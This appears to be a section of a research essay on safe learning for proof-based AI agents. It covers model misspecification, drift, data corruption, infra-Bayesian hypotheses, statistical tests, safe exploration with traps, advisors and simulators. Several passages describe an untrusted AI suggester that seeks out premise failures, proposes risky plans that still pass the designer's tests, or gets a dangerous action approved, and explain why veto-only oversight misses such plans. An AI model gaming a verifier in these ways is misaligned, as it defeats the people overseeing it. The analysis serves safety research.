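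*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example of such oscillation. A learner assumes that coin flips are i.i.d., but the sequence is one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After about a million flips, two-thirds are tails, and a 99% Hoeffding interval extends only 0.002 in each direction. The next million flips are all heads, which makes two-thirds of all the flips heads, and the two million after that are tails.

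Some simple models are useful even to a small agent. A table of six probabilities describes a die well because the molecular details it omits behave like fresh noise on each roll. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process too complex for it to simulate. For example, one well-chosen question can reveal which of two hard-to-compute functions is producing the answers. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that no class people could write down and feasibly learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. The second point seems right, but a proof about a ramp needs much less than an exact description. In practice, it matters more whether the details a model omits persist, as the weather does, or respond to the agent.

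Other agents can respond to a model or to the behavior it produces. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the builders, who can see the map, deliberately build a different route. The road always has a definite route, but every map is wrong once the builders have read it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the more ordinary example of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous vehicle drives. A table learned while the vehicle was cautious may stop being accurate once drivers know that the vehicle always gives way.

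When several agents learn about each other, it can be impossible for realizability to hold for all of them at once. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy is in some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may be outside it, so a player who adopts it makes the other player's assumption false. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general solution to this problem, known as the grain of truth problem. Their solution uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that can answer questions about machines with access to the same oracle, and it requires agents with unlimited computing power.

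An agent's own actions can also change the dynamics. If each crossing wears the ramp a little smoother, the robot collected its data on a rougher ramp than the one it will cross next.

### Allowing for a known error

The simplest repair is to assume that the model is only approximately right and widen the set accordingly. Suppose that, at every visit to a pair, the distribution of the next state is within an L1 distance η of one fixed distribution. If r is the usual radius and q is the distribution at the next visit, then

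‖q − p̂‖₁ ≤ r + 2η

One η covers the difference between past visits and the fixed distribution, and the other covers the difference between that distribution and the next visit. In the robot example, the slip probability is always within 0.1 of 0.1, which gives η = 0.2. With plenty of data, the widened set allows any slip probability up to about 0.21. The resulting limit on the probability of two slips in a row is about 0.044, which is valid but 22 times the true risk.

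Adding η to the premise also changes the theorem. The robust target theorem evaluated the action and the fallback under a single fixed model M. Now the model may differ at every step, so the proof has to cover every sequence of models in the set. Because 2η doesn't shrink with more data, the possible error over a long plan has a floor that learning can't lower.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use the same idea for Gaussian processes. They assume that the true function f is everywhere within ε of some function with norm at most B. Their widened band covers the nearby function, and adding ε extends it to f. After t readings,

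|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + ε√t/√λ) · σ(x) + ε

An earlier example had a hundred moisture readings near 30%, which gave a margin of about 0.12 there. If ε is 0.05, that margin rises to about 0.22. At 60%, far from the readings, the extra margin is about 2.5, and it grows with more readings near 30%, because the systematic errors in those readings could all be in the same direction.

Bogunovic and Krause study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks actions to maximize its total reward. They prove that, in the general case, the total loss after T rounds must grow at least in proportion to εT. They also give an algorithm that nearly matches their best guarantee without ε as an input. But its guarantee, like UCRL2's regret bound, is about total reward, and a verifier can't compute the margin in the formula without ε.

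With common kernels, a designer can make ε as small as they like by increasing B, but the data can't confirm either value. Appel and Kosoy (2025) raise a further objection in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which is that repairs of this kind typically require the model to be a good approximation everywhere, while realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions.

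### Allowing for drift

If the probabilities change over time, old data become less relevant. Researchers commonly measure the change with a variation budget. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses one budget for rewards and another for transitions. With p_t as the transition model at time t, a simple version of the transition budget is

V = Σ over t of max over (s, a) of ‖p_(t+1)(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a)‖₁

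*Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds up the changes from one episode to the next in the same way. Such a budget covers both slow drift and sudden jumps (*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, 2020).

A total budget for change is a weak premise because the change could happen all at once. Suppose the transition probabilities for the ramp may change by a total of 0.4 over ten years. They could stay constant for nine years and then change by the full 0.4 tonight, which could raise the slip probability by 20 percentage points. A proof about tomorrow's crossing has to allow for this, no matter how much data the robot has.

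A proof needs a limit on how fast the probabilities can change. If they move by an L1 distance of at most v between visits to a pair, and the verifier uses a window of the last n visits, fixed in advance, then

‖q − p̂‖₁ ≤ r(n) + v(n + 1)/2

where r(n) is the usual radius for n visits. A longer window reduces r(n) but includes older data. In the five-state houseplant example, with v = 0.0001, the best window is about 1,270 visits and gives a radius of 0.19. With stable probabilities, the same agent could reach 0.1 after 2,062 visits and keep improving. With drift, 0.19 is the limit however long the log is.

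Learning algorithms can do well with only a total budget because their guarantees cover long-run performance. The measure is dynamic regret, the total shortfall from the best policy at each time. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that, with high probability, it grows no faster than about

S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · Δ^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3)

where Δ is the total budget for changes in rewards and transitions, H is the number of steps in an episode and T is the total number of steps. For a fixed Δ, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But the bound still allows the agent to do badly for a while after each jump.

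When Δ is unknown, *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) suggests trying a range of window sizes and adjusting the choice as results come in, but leaves the analysis for later work. A window that has worked well so far may still be too long for the next change, so this approach doesn't supply a value of v that a verifier could use.

### Allowing for tampered data

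A different assumption is that the world is stable but something has interfered with part of the record. If at most c of the n outcomes for a pair are wrong, then

‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≤ r + 2c/n

because changing one outcome moves the observed frequencies by at most 2/n. This holds even if an adversary sees all the outcomes before deciding which to change. With 2,062 visits and c = 50, the radius rises from 0.1 to about 0.15.

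Bounds on rare events are more sensitive to corrupted data, so an attacker can hide a danger by changing only a few rows. After 2,062 trials in which the soil was never soggy, the exact bound capped the daily chance of soggy soil at 0.33%. If up to ten of those outcomes could be wrong, the soil might have been soggy in all ten, and the cap rises to about 1.2%.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) studies an adversary that controls both rewards and transitions in C of the episodes, where the agent doesn't know C. If the corrupted episodes all come at the start, when standard algorithms do most of their exploring, the damage can be permanent. The paper's goal is algorithms whose performance declines gradually as C grows. In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) obtained bounds in which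 a term for corruption is added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) covers learned transition models, with hacked maps and altered traffic signs as examples of corruption. Its algorithm weights observations according to how uncertain they are.

As with drift, an algorithm can perform well without being given C, but a verifier needs a number for c. The repair also supports only conclusions about uncorrupted transitions. If the designer counted the slips on wet days as corrupted data, the premise would correctly describe dry days, but the load would still tip over on wet days.

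### Assuming only a partial description

In infra-Bayesianism, which developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on learning theory and AI alignment, a hypothesis can give a set of probability distributions for what follows each action, rather than just one. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in that set. The actual distribution may change each time and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

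The hypothesis "the slip probability on each crossing is between 0 and 20%" is true for the robot, although it leaves out the weather. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probability distributions can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, because their behaviour may depend on their earlier dealings with the robot.

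The agent judges each action by its worst case. If h(x) is the set of distributions that hypothesis h allows after action x, and r is the reward, the hypothesis guarantees a value of

V_h = max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r]

The agent's regret is its shortfall from this guaranteed value for the true hypothesis, which the agent doesn't know. Appel and Kosoy prove that, over T episodes of H steps each, an agent can keep this regret to about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the best of their guarantees.

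Gelb illustrates the worst-case rule with a betting game that resembles the case of the coin the suggester had already seen. Omega, a powerful predictor, knows the answers to two yes-no questions and how Bob would answer each. Omega picks one question, and Bob wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob thinks he has an even chance of being right on each question. But if the answers are independent, he has a one-in-four chance of being right on both. If Omega picks a question Bob gets wrong whenever there is one, Bob loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian agent, allows for every way Omega might choose the question, so she declines to bet.

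Aryal and colleagues built the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It represents its beliefs as a finite set of evaluators, each of which scores a plan as λ times its expected return plus an offset b. The agent judges each plan by its lowest score. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds the value the plan would have earned in them to b, which keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans. This update reduces to Bayes' rule when all the uncertainty is probabilistic. In an environment where it was not, Aryal and colleagues report lower worst-case regret than for classical agents. The agent also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on someone's prediction of the agent's choice. So far the implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes.

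Computation is a serious obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special case where the reward and the constraints on average outcomes are linear and the sets of actions and outcomes are balls. They also showed that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard.

A more basic difficulty for a proof-based agent is that weak hypotheses are hard to rule out. Suppose the class contains, for every u, the hypothesis that the slip probability never exceeds u. If the probability is always below 20%, it is also always below 50%, so no data from such a world can count against the 50% hypothesis. Even after a million crossings, a proof that covers every hypothesis the data haven't ruled out must cover the weakest one.

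Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm avoids this problem by being optimistic. It keeps a region of possible average outcomes, which starts very small and grows only when something happens outside it. The learner may never discover the whole constraint, because the adversary may never use some of its freedom. Unused freedom doesn't increase the learner's regret. But a proof about the next action has to hold even if the adversary uses that freedom for the first time, so it needs a region that contains everything the world might do, whereas Kosoy and Pathak's region stays approximately inside the true constraint.

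Partial descriptions can still be useful when people specify the uncertain part by hand. A designer could assume that the probability of a slip is at most 20% at each step, however it varies, learn the robot's battery use from data, and combine the two with the robust Bellman step. The probability of two slips in a row would then be at most 0.04, even if the weather changed. The designer would still need to justify the 20% limit.

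All these repairs weaken the original premise. Setting η, ε, v or c to zero, or allowing only one distribution in each set, recovers the original, so the weaker premise is true whenever the original is, and in many other cases. But it is still a claim about the next transition, and the recorded data can't prove it.

### What tests can establish

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data are consistent with the model class. Suppose the robot crosses the ramp twice a day for 3,000 days. If slips were independent with a probability of 1% per crossing, the expected number of days with two slips would be about 0.3. With the hidden weather, it is 6. A test that rejects the model if there are three or more such days has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% and a 94% chance of detecting the dependence between slips.

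A verifier can also compare the confidence sets from two parts of the log. If the sets have no model in common, the probabilities have probably changed. In Gelb's coin sequence, the interval for the probability of tails is close to two-thirds after a million flips and close to one-third after two million, so the i.i.d. assumption clearly fails this test.

A verifier can run such tests without using any of δ. If a test rejects the model, the agent takes its fallback action, so a false alarm never leads the verifier to approve a bad action.

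Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. When the robot crossed the ramp once a day, the slips were exactly i.i.d., so no test on that log could have revealed the danger of crossing twice. More generally, for any world that satisfies the premise, there could be another that is identical until tonight but violates it from tomorrow on. Every possible log up to tonight has the same probability in both worlds, so a test that usually accepts the first must accept the second just as often. A designer can limit a test's false-alarm rate, but can't limit its chance of missing a violation without further assumptions about which violations are possible.

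Testing while the agent acts helps with later changes, but it may detect them only after the harm it is meant to prevent. A monitor could use the imaginary gambler from the confidence sequences and bet, after each slip, that the next crossing on the same day has a 20% chance of another slip. If the premise caps the slip probability at 1.3%, a slip on that next crossing multiplies the gambler's money by about 15, and a safe crossing multiplies it by about 0.81. The monitor can reject the premise at a 1% false-alarm rate once the money has grown a hundredfold, but this typically takes a dozen or more bets, by which time the load has probably tipped over two or three times.

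There is a reasonable case for accepting premises that have only survived tests. Handwritten premises about brakes or the mass of a drone are no better proven, and engineers rely on them every day. A learned premise with a stated model class, a list of assumptions and automatic tests may be easier to correct than a sentence in a specification that nobody checks again. Requiring certainty about the model class would rule out every premise about the physical world.

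The case against is stronger when the suggester is untrusted. Engineers' premises have usually survived tests in many settings where nobody was searching for situations in which they fail, but an untrusted suggester may do just that. If it noticed that slips cluster, it could propose double crossings on wet days while the log still passed every test the designer had chosen.

Tests are therefore most useful when failures are frequent enough to detect and mild enough to recover from. A robot that occasionally drops a parcel can rely on a tested premise and revise it after a few accidents. If an action could cause irreversible harm the first time it fails, a clean test record is weak evidence, and the designer needs a reason from outside the log to believe that the list of states is complete, such as knowledge of what makes ramps slippery.

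## How can such an agent collect its data before it can prove anything?

Before the houseplant's owner first waters dry soil, the chance p that watering leaves it moist could be anything from 0 to 1. Watering has an expected value of p, and the fallback of leaving the plant alone is worth 0.5, so watering is worse in every model with p below 0.5. The suggester therefore can't prove the robust target theorem, and the agent leaves the plant alone. The next morning the soil is still dry, and the log has one more row about leaving dry soil alone. After 10,000 such mornings the agent still knows nothing about watering, even if watering works 99 times in 100. Six planned waterings, all successful, would raise the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval to 0.54, which is enough for a proof, but the agent can't do the first one because it doesn't have that proof yet.

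Counting the value of information doesn't help. Suppose the suggester proposes to water once and continue only if that goes well. If p is 0, the experiment loses part of a day's value and brings no benefit, so the fallback is strictly better in that model. Because the proof has to cover every model, the agent can't justify any experiment that could be a pure loss. The designer could choose a fallback that waters at random once a week, but would then have to know already that watering is safe.

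### Optimism in a world with traps

UCRL2 and R-MAX avoid this deadlock because their optimism leads them to try unknown actions. A designer could use one of them to gather the data and switch to proofs later, but their guarantees don't protect an agent that can make a fatal mistake.

Suppose the owner finds an unlabelled bottle of weedkiller under the sink. A living plant is worth 0.5 a day and a dead one nothing, and each day counts 0.99 times as much as the day before. The agent already knows what happens if it leaves the plant alone, but it has never poured the bottle on the plant. R-MAX treats an untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward, so it empties the bottle over the plant on the first day and loses the plant's future value of 50.

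This is consistent with R-MAX's PAC-MDP guarantee, which limits the number of steps on which the agent's expected future reward is well below the best achievable from its current state. Pouring the weedkiller is one such step. After that, every policy has an expected future reward of zero, so anything the agent does counts as optimal.

UCRL2's regret bound doesn't apply, because the diameter is infinite. *REGAL* (2012) and *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extend such bounds to weakly communicating MDPs, which can have infinite diameter. These MDPs still have no traps, because the only states the agent can't return to are ones it would eventually leave whatever it did. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent must be able to recover from mistakes for its average regret to shrink to zero.

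A better algorithm would not remove this difficulty. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world in which action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world the two actions are swapped. No agent can do well in both worlds without knowing which one it is in. An agent that falls back on action *a* will be safe in the first world, but only because whoever chose that fallback knew or guessed which world it was.

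### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than low regret. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, however much it lost on the way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous if the agent has to achieve it in every computable environment.

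The proof starts with an agent that has tried some plan only a few times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Another possible world matches everything the agent has seen, but one more try there would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that never tries again isn't asymptotically optimal in that world. To be asymptotically optimal, an agent must therefore keep trying every computable plan. If a plan has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, it will eventually do so. The only exception is when all such opportunities disappear, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

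The theorem assumes that the real world never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues say the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. They consider it reasonable that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, may stop exploring when it judges the risk too high.

So even a well-designed proof-based agent may leave some actions untried forever. The theorem covers agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. To explore and survive, an agent needs knowledge that rules out some of these worlds.

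### Exploring only where there is a way back

Safe exploration methods generally limit the harm an experiment can do but don't require the experiment to be at least as good as the fallback. A proof-based agent would likewise have to settle for proving that an experiment's harm is limited while it gathers data.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets an agent explore only while it can probably return home. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy brings it home with probability at least 0.98, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the transition model.

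The agent has to fix its return policy without knowing which model is true. Suppose the way back is to the left in one model and upwards in another, and the agent considers both equally likely. Each model has a route home, but the agent doesn't know which one to take. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They plan with the average transition model and subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition.

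They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. They scored each explorer by how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) in its map over 15,000 steps. An explorer with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The safe explorer scored 7,680 at level 0.98, 12,660 at level 0.90 and 35,975 at level 0.70. At level 1.0, safe exploration was impossible. At the three lower levels, the safety condition therefore increased what the rover learned, at least on terrain where an explorer without one soon gets stuck.

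The rover started with a height map made from orbit, an estimate of the map's accuracy, and known limits on the slopes it could handle. It could also measure the height of distant ground before driving there. Sets built from counts provide no such advance information, because they treat each state-action pair separately. Watering dry soil a million times does not shrink the set for a pair the agent has never tried. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about a pair before trying it.

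Their guarantee also holds only on average over prior beliefs, which is weaker than coverage. A proof-based agent would have to show that a single return policy works in every model in its confidence set.

### Growing a safe region outwards

The agent can also use smoothness to learn about places it hasn't visited. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that every state has an unknown safety score, which must stay above a threshold, and that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent starts in a few states known to be safe.

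For example, suppose the threshold is 0 and L is 0.2 per metre. If the agent's measurements show that the score at its starting point is at least 0.6, every place within 3 metres is safe. It can then drive 3 metres and measure again. If the score there is at least 0.4, the safe region extends another 2 metres. The algorithm, SafeMDP, also requires a safe route to each new state and a safe route back. Among the states that could enlarge the region, it visits the one it is least certain about.

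Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. But the theorem assumes that the agent already knows the transition model exactly and that each action has only one possible result, so SafeMDP learns only which states are unsafe.

In a simulation on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 iterations. Alternatives that lacked one or more of its safety checks got stuck or attempted a dangerous move. However, Turchetta and colleagues set the confidence band by hand, to about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, instead of using the theorem's band. They also tuned the kernel to get safe and useful results.

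*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to the dynamics themselves. Its method, whose Lyapunov test an earlier section described, verifies a region from which the current policy always brings the system back to its target. To collect data, the agent picks the state and action it is most uncertain about, among those that are certain to keep the system inside that region according to the learned band. The new measurement narrows the band, the test succeeds at more states, and the region grows. In an illustrative run, the region reached its largest safe size after 30 measurements.

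This comes closest to what a proof-based agent needs, because the agent can verify each experiment before carrying it out. But Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions, because in a system that can change abruptly, a slightly different action might have completely different results. They assume a policy that already works near the target, an approximate model of the system, a suitable Lyapunov function, and limits on how quickly the dynamics and the policy can change.

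### Learning with a recovery policy

If a backup controller can rescue the system, the agent doesn't have to verify its own plans in full. It only needs to show that the rescue would still work after its next action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies this idea using a simple backup controller and a region that the system never leaves while that controller is in charge. Before each action, a shield uses a Gaussian process to predict the states that would follow if the backup controller took over right after it. The shield allows the action only if the predicted states stay safe and end up inside the region.

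Goodall tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. By the end of training, the measured probability of staying safe was 1.000 on every task, while the theoretical lower bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. The method earned the highest reward of all the fully safe methods on seven of the ten tasks, even though two competing shields had exact models of the dynamics. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that only penalises violations, had a measured safety probability of zero on four tasks.

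These figures don't show that the method solves the starting problem. The Gaussian process first learns from random actions, and Goodall reports safety violations early in training, before the model was accurate. The theorem assumes that the model is well calibrated and that the predicted states follow a normal distribution. In the basic obstacle-avoidance task, Goodall's tests rejected normality at 13 of 21 prediction steps.

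In the hardest task, by contrast, which used a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the verified region was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright for the whole episode only because the backup controller chose every action, so it never left its fallback, like the agent with the unwatered plant.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, drop the ready-made backup controller and learn one alongside the main policy. If the method knows the transition probabilities, its guarantee holds from the first step. If it estimates them from counts, the guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every state-action pair roughly

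(H/ε)² · S · ln(SA/δ)

times, where H is the number of steps within which danger has to show itself and ε is the error allowed at each step. For five states, two actions, H = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.01, this is about 35 million tries per pair, leaving aside a constant factor. The requirement includes the pairs that cause the harm. In the experiments, which took place in small simulated worlds where a violation costs nothing, the method almost always reached the intended safety level by the end of training.

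### Learning from an advisor

A person who knows the environment can also take the risky first steps. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, whose action takes effect and appears in the log. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in each state, it picks the best long-term action with at least some fixed probability.

Under the first assumption, if the advisor took an action in some state, that action isn't a trap there, so one observation can replace thousands of trials. This is a deduction, so it uses none of δ. Kosoy's agent takes an action on its own only if every hypothesis it still considers plausible gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. A proof-based agent could similarly use "ask the advisor" as its fallback, and its log would then include whatever the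 advisor tries.

Kosoy proved that the agent needs help on a shrinking fraction of steps as its planning horizon grows. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer raises the limit on delegations only tenfold, and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But the analysis requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the worst-case bound grows quickly with the length of the list. If there are 1,000 hypotheses and the bound's unspecified constant is assumed to be 1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds 10¹⁸ steps.

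*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a result for infinitely many states by letting the agent transfer what it learns between similar ones. The agent's regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of time steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that earlier results without an advisor needed a policy known to be safe with some margin, periodic resets, and a way to observe the safety costs.

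Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that asks a mentor to act whenever it expects to learn a lot. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking. The mentor can be far from optimal, but the exploration is only as safe as the mentor's behaviour.

They also warn against relying on a mentor only to veto dangerous actions. A person may never carry out some harmful sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but fail to recognise it as harmful when someone else proposes it. A hostile proposer would look for such sequences, so a mentor who acts is safer than one who approves the proposer's plans.

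### Other people's logs and simulators

An agent may be able to start with the records of human operators who have already taken the risks. The coverage theorem for sets built from counts doesn't depend on who chose the actions, so the agent can use these records if they include whatever influenced the operators' choices. However, the records may omit failures. Suppose an action destroys the machine and the log entry for that trial in 10 of 1,000 trials. The other 990 entries contain no failures, so with an error allowance of 0.001 the exact upper bound on the risk is below 0.70%, although the true risk is 1%.

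In a simulator, the agent can ruin plants without doing real damage, so R-MAX's optimism is harmless and data are easy to collect. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learned the intervals for their shield this way. But the data describe the simulator, so a proof about the real world needs a further premise, for example that the simulator's transition probabilities are within an L1 distance of η of the real ones for every state and action. The verifier then has to widen the confidence set by η, no matter how much simulator data it has. By the simulation lemma, even a mismatch of 0.01 can change the probability of a disaster within 20 steps by up to 0.1. Kosoy doubts that simulators capture enough of the physical world to train systems for spacecraft or surgery. Real data can test the simulator for actions the agent has already taken, but for an untried action, η has to come from someone who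 understands the physics.

### What someone still has to write down

To prove that an untried action is not fatal, the agent needs a premise from outside its log. The methods differ in which premise they use.

| Source of data | What someone must supply first |
|---|---|
| Exploring with a way back (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Prior beliefs about every transition, a home state, a way to learn about states before entering them |
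| Growing a safe region (Turchetta and colleagues) | Safe starting states, limits on how the safety score varies, the exact transition model |
| Growing a stable region (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | A policy that works near the target, a rough model, a Lyapunov function, smoothness limits |
| Recovery policy (Goodall) | A backup controller, a region it never leaves, a model that is already accurate |
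| Advisor (Kosoy) | Someone who avoids traps, a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| Logs | Assurance that nothing relevant is missing, including failures |
| Simulator | A limit on its difference from the world |

For an everyday task, the handwritten part can be very small. The full transition model of the five-state houseplant has 50 entries, but the owner could start learning about dry soil with a single sentence saying that one watering never does lasting harm and loses at most 0.5 in value. The designer could then allow 75 trial waterings. By the earlier calculation, that would probably be enough for a proof if the true success rate is 0.8. If watering never works, the trials lose at most 37.5, the value of 75 dry days.

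The same kind of sentence is much harder to justify for a valve, a spacecraft or a drug. It is also false for the unlabelled bottle, and nothing in the agent's log would reveal this before the first pour. The designer therefore has to supply the sentence. If a suggester could add it for any action, it could get the weedkiller approved as an experiment.
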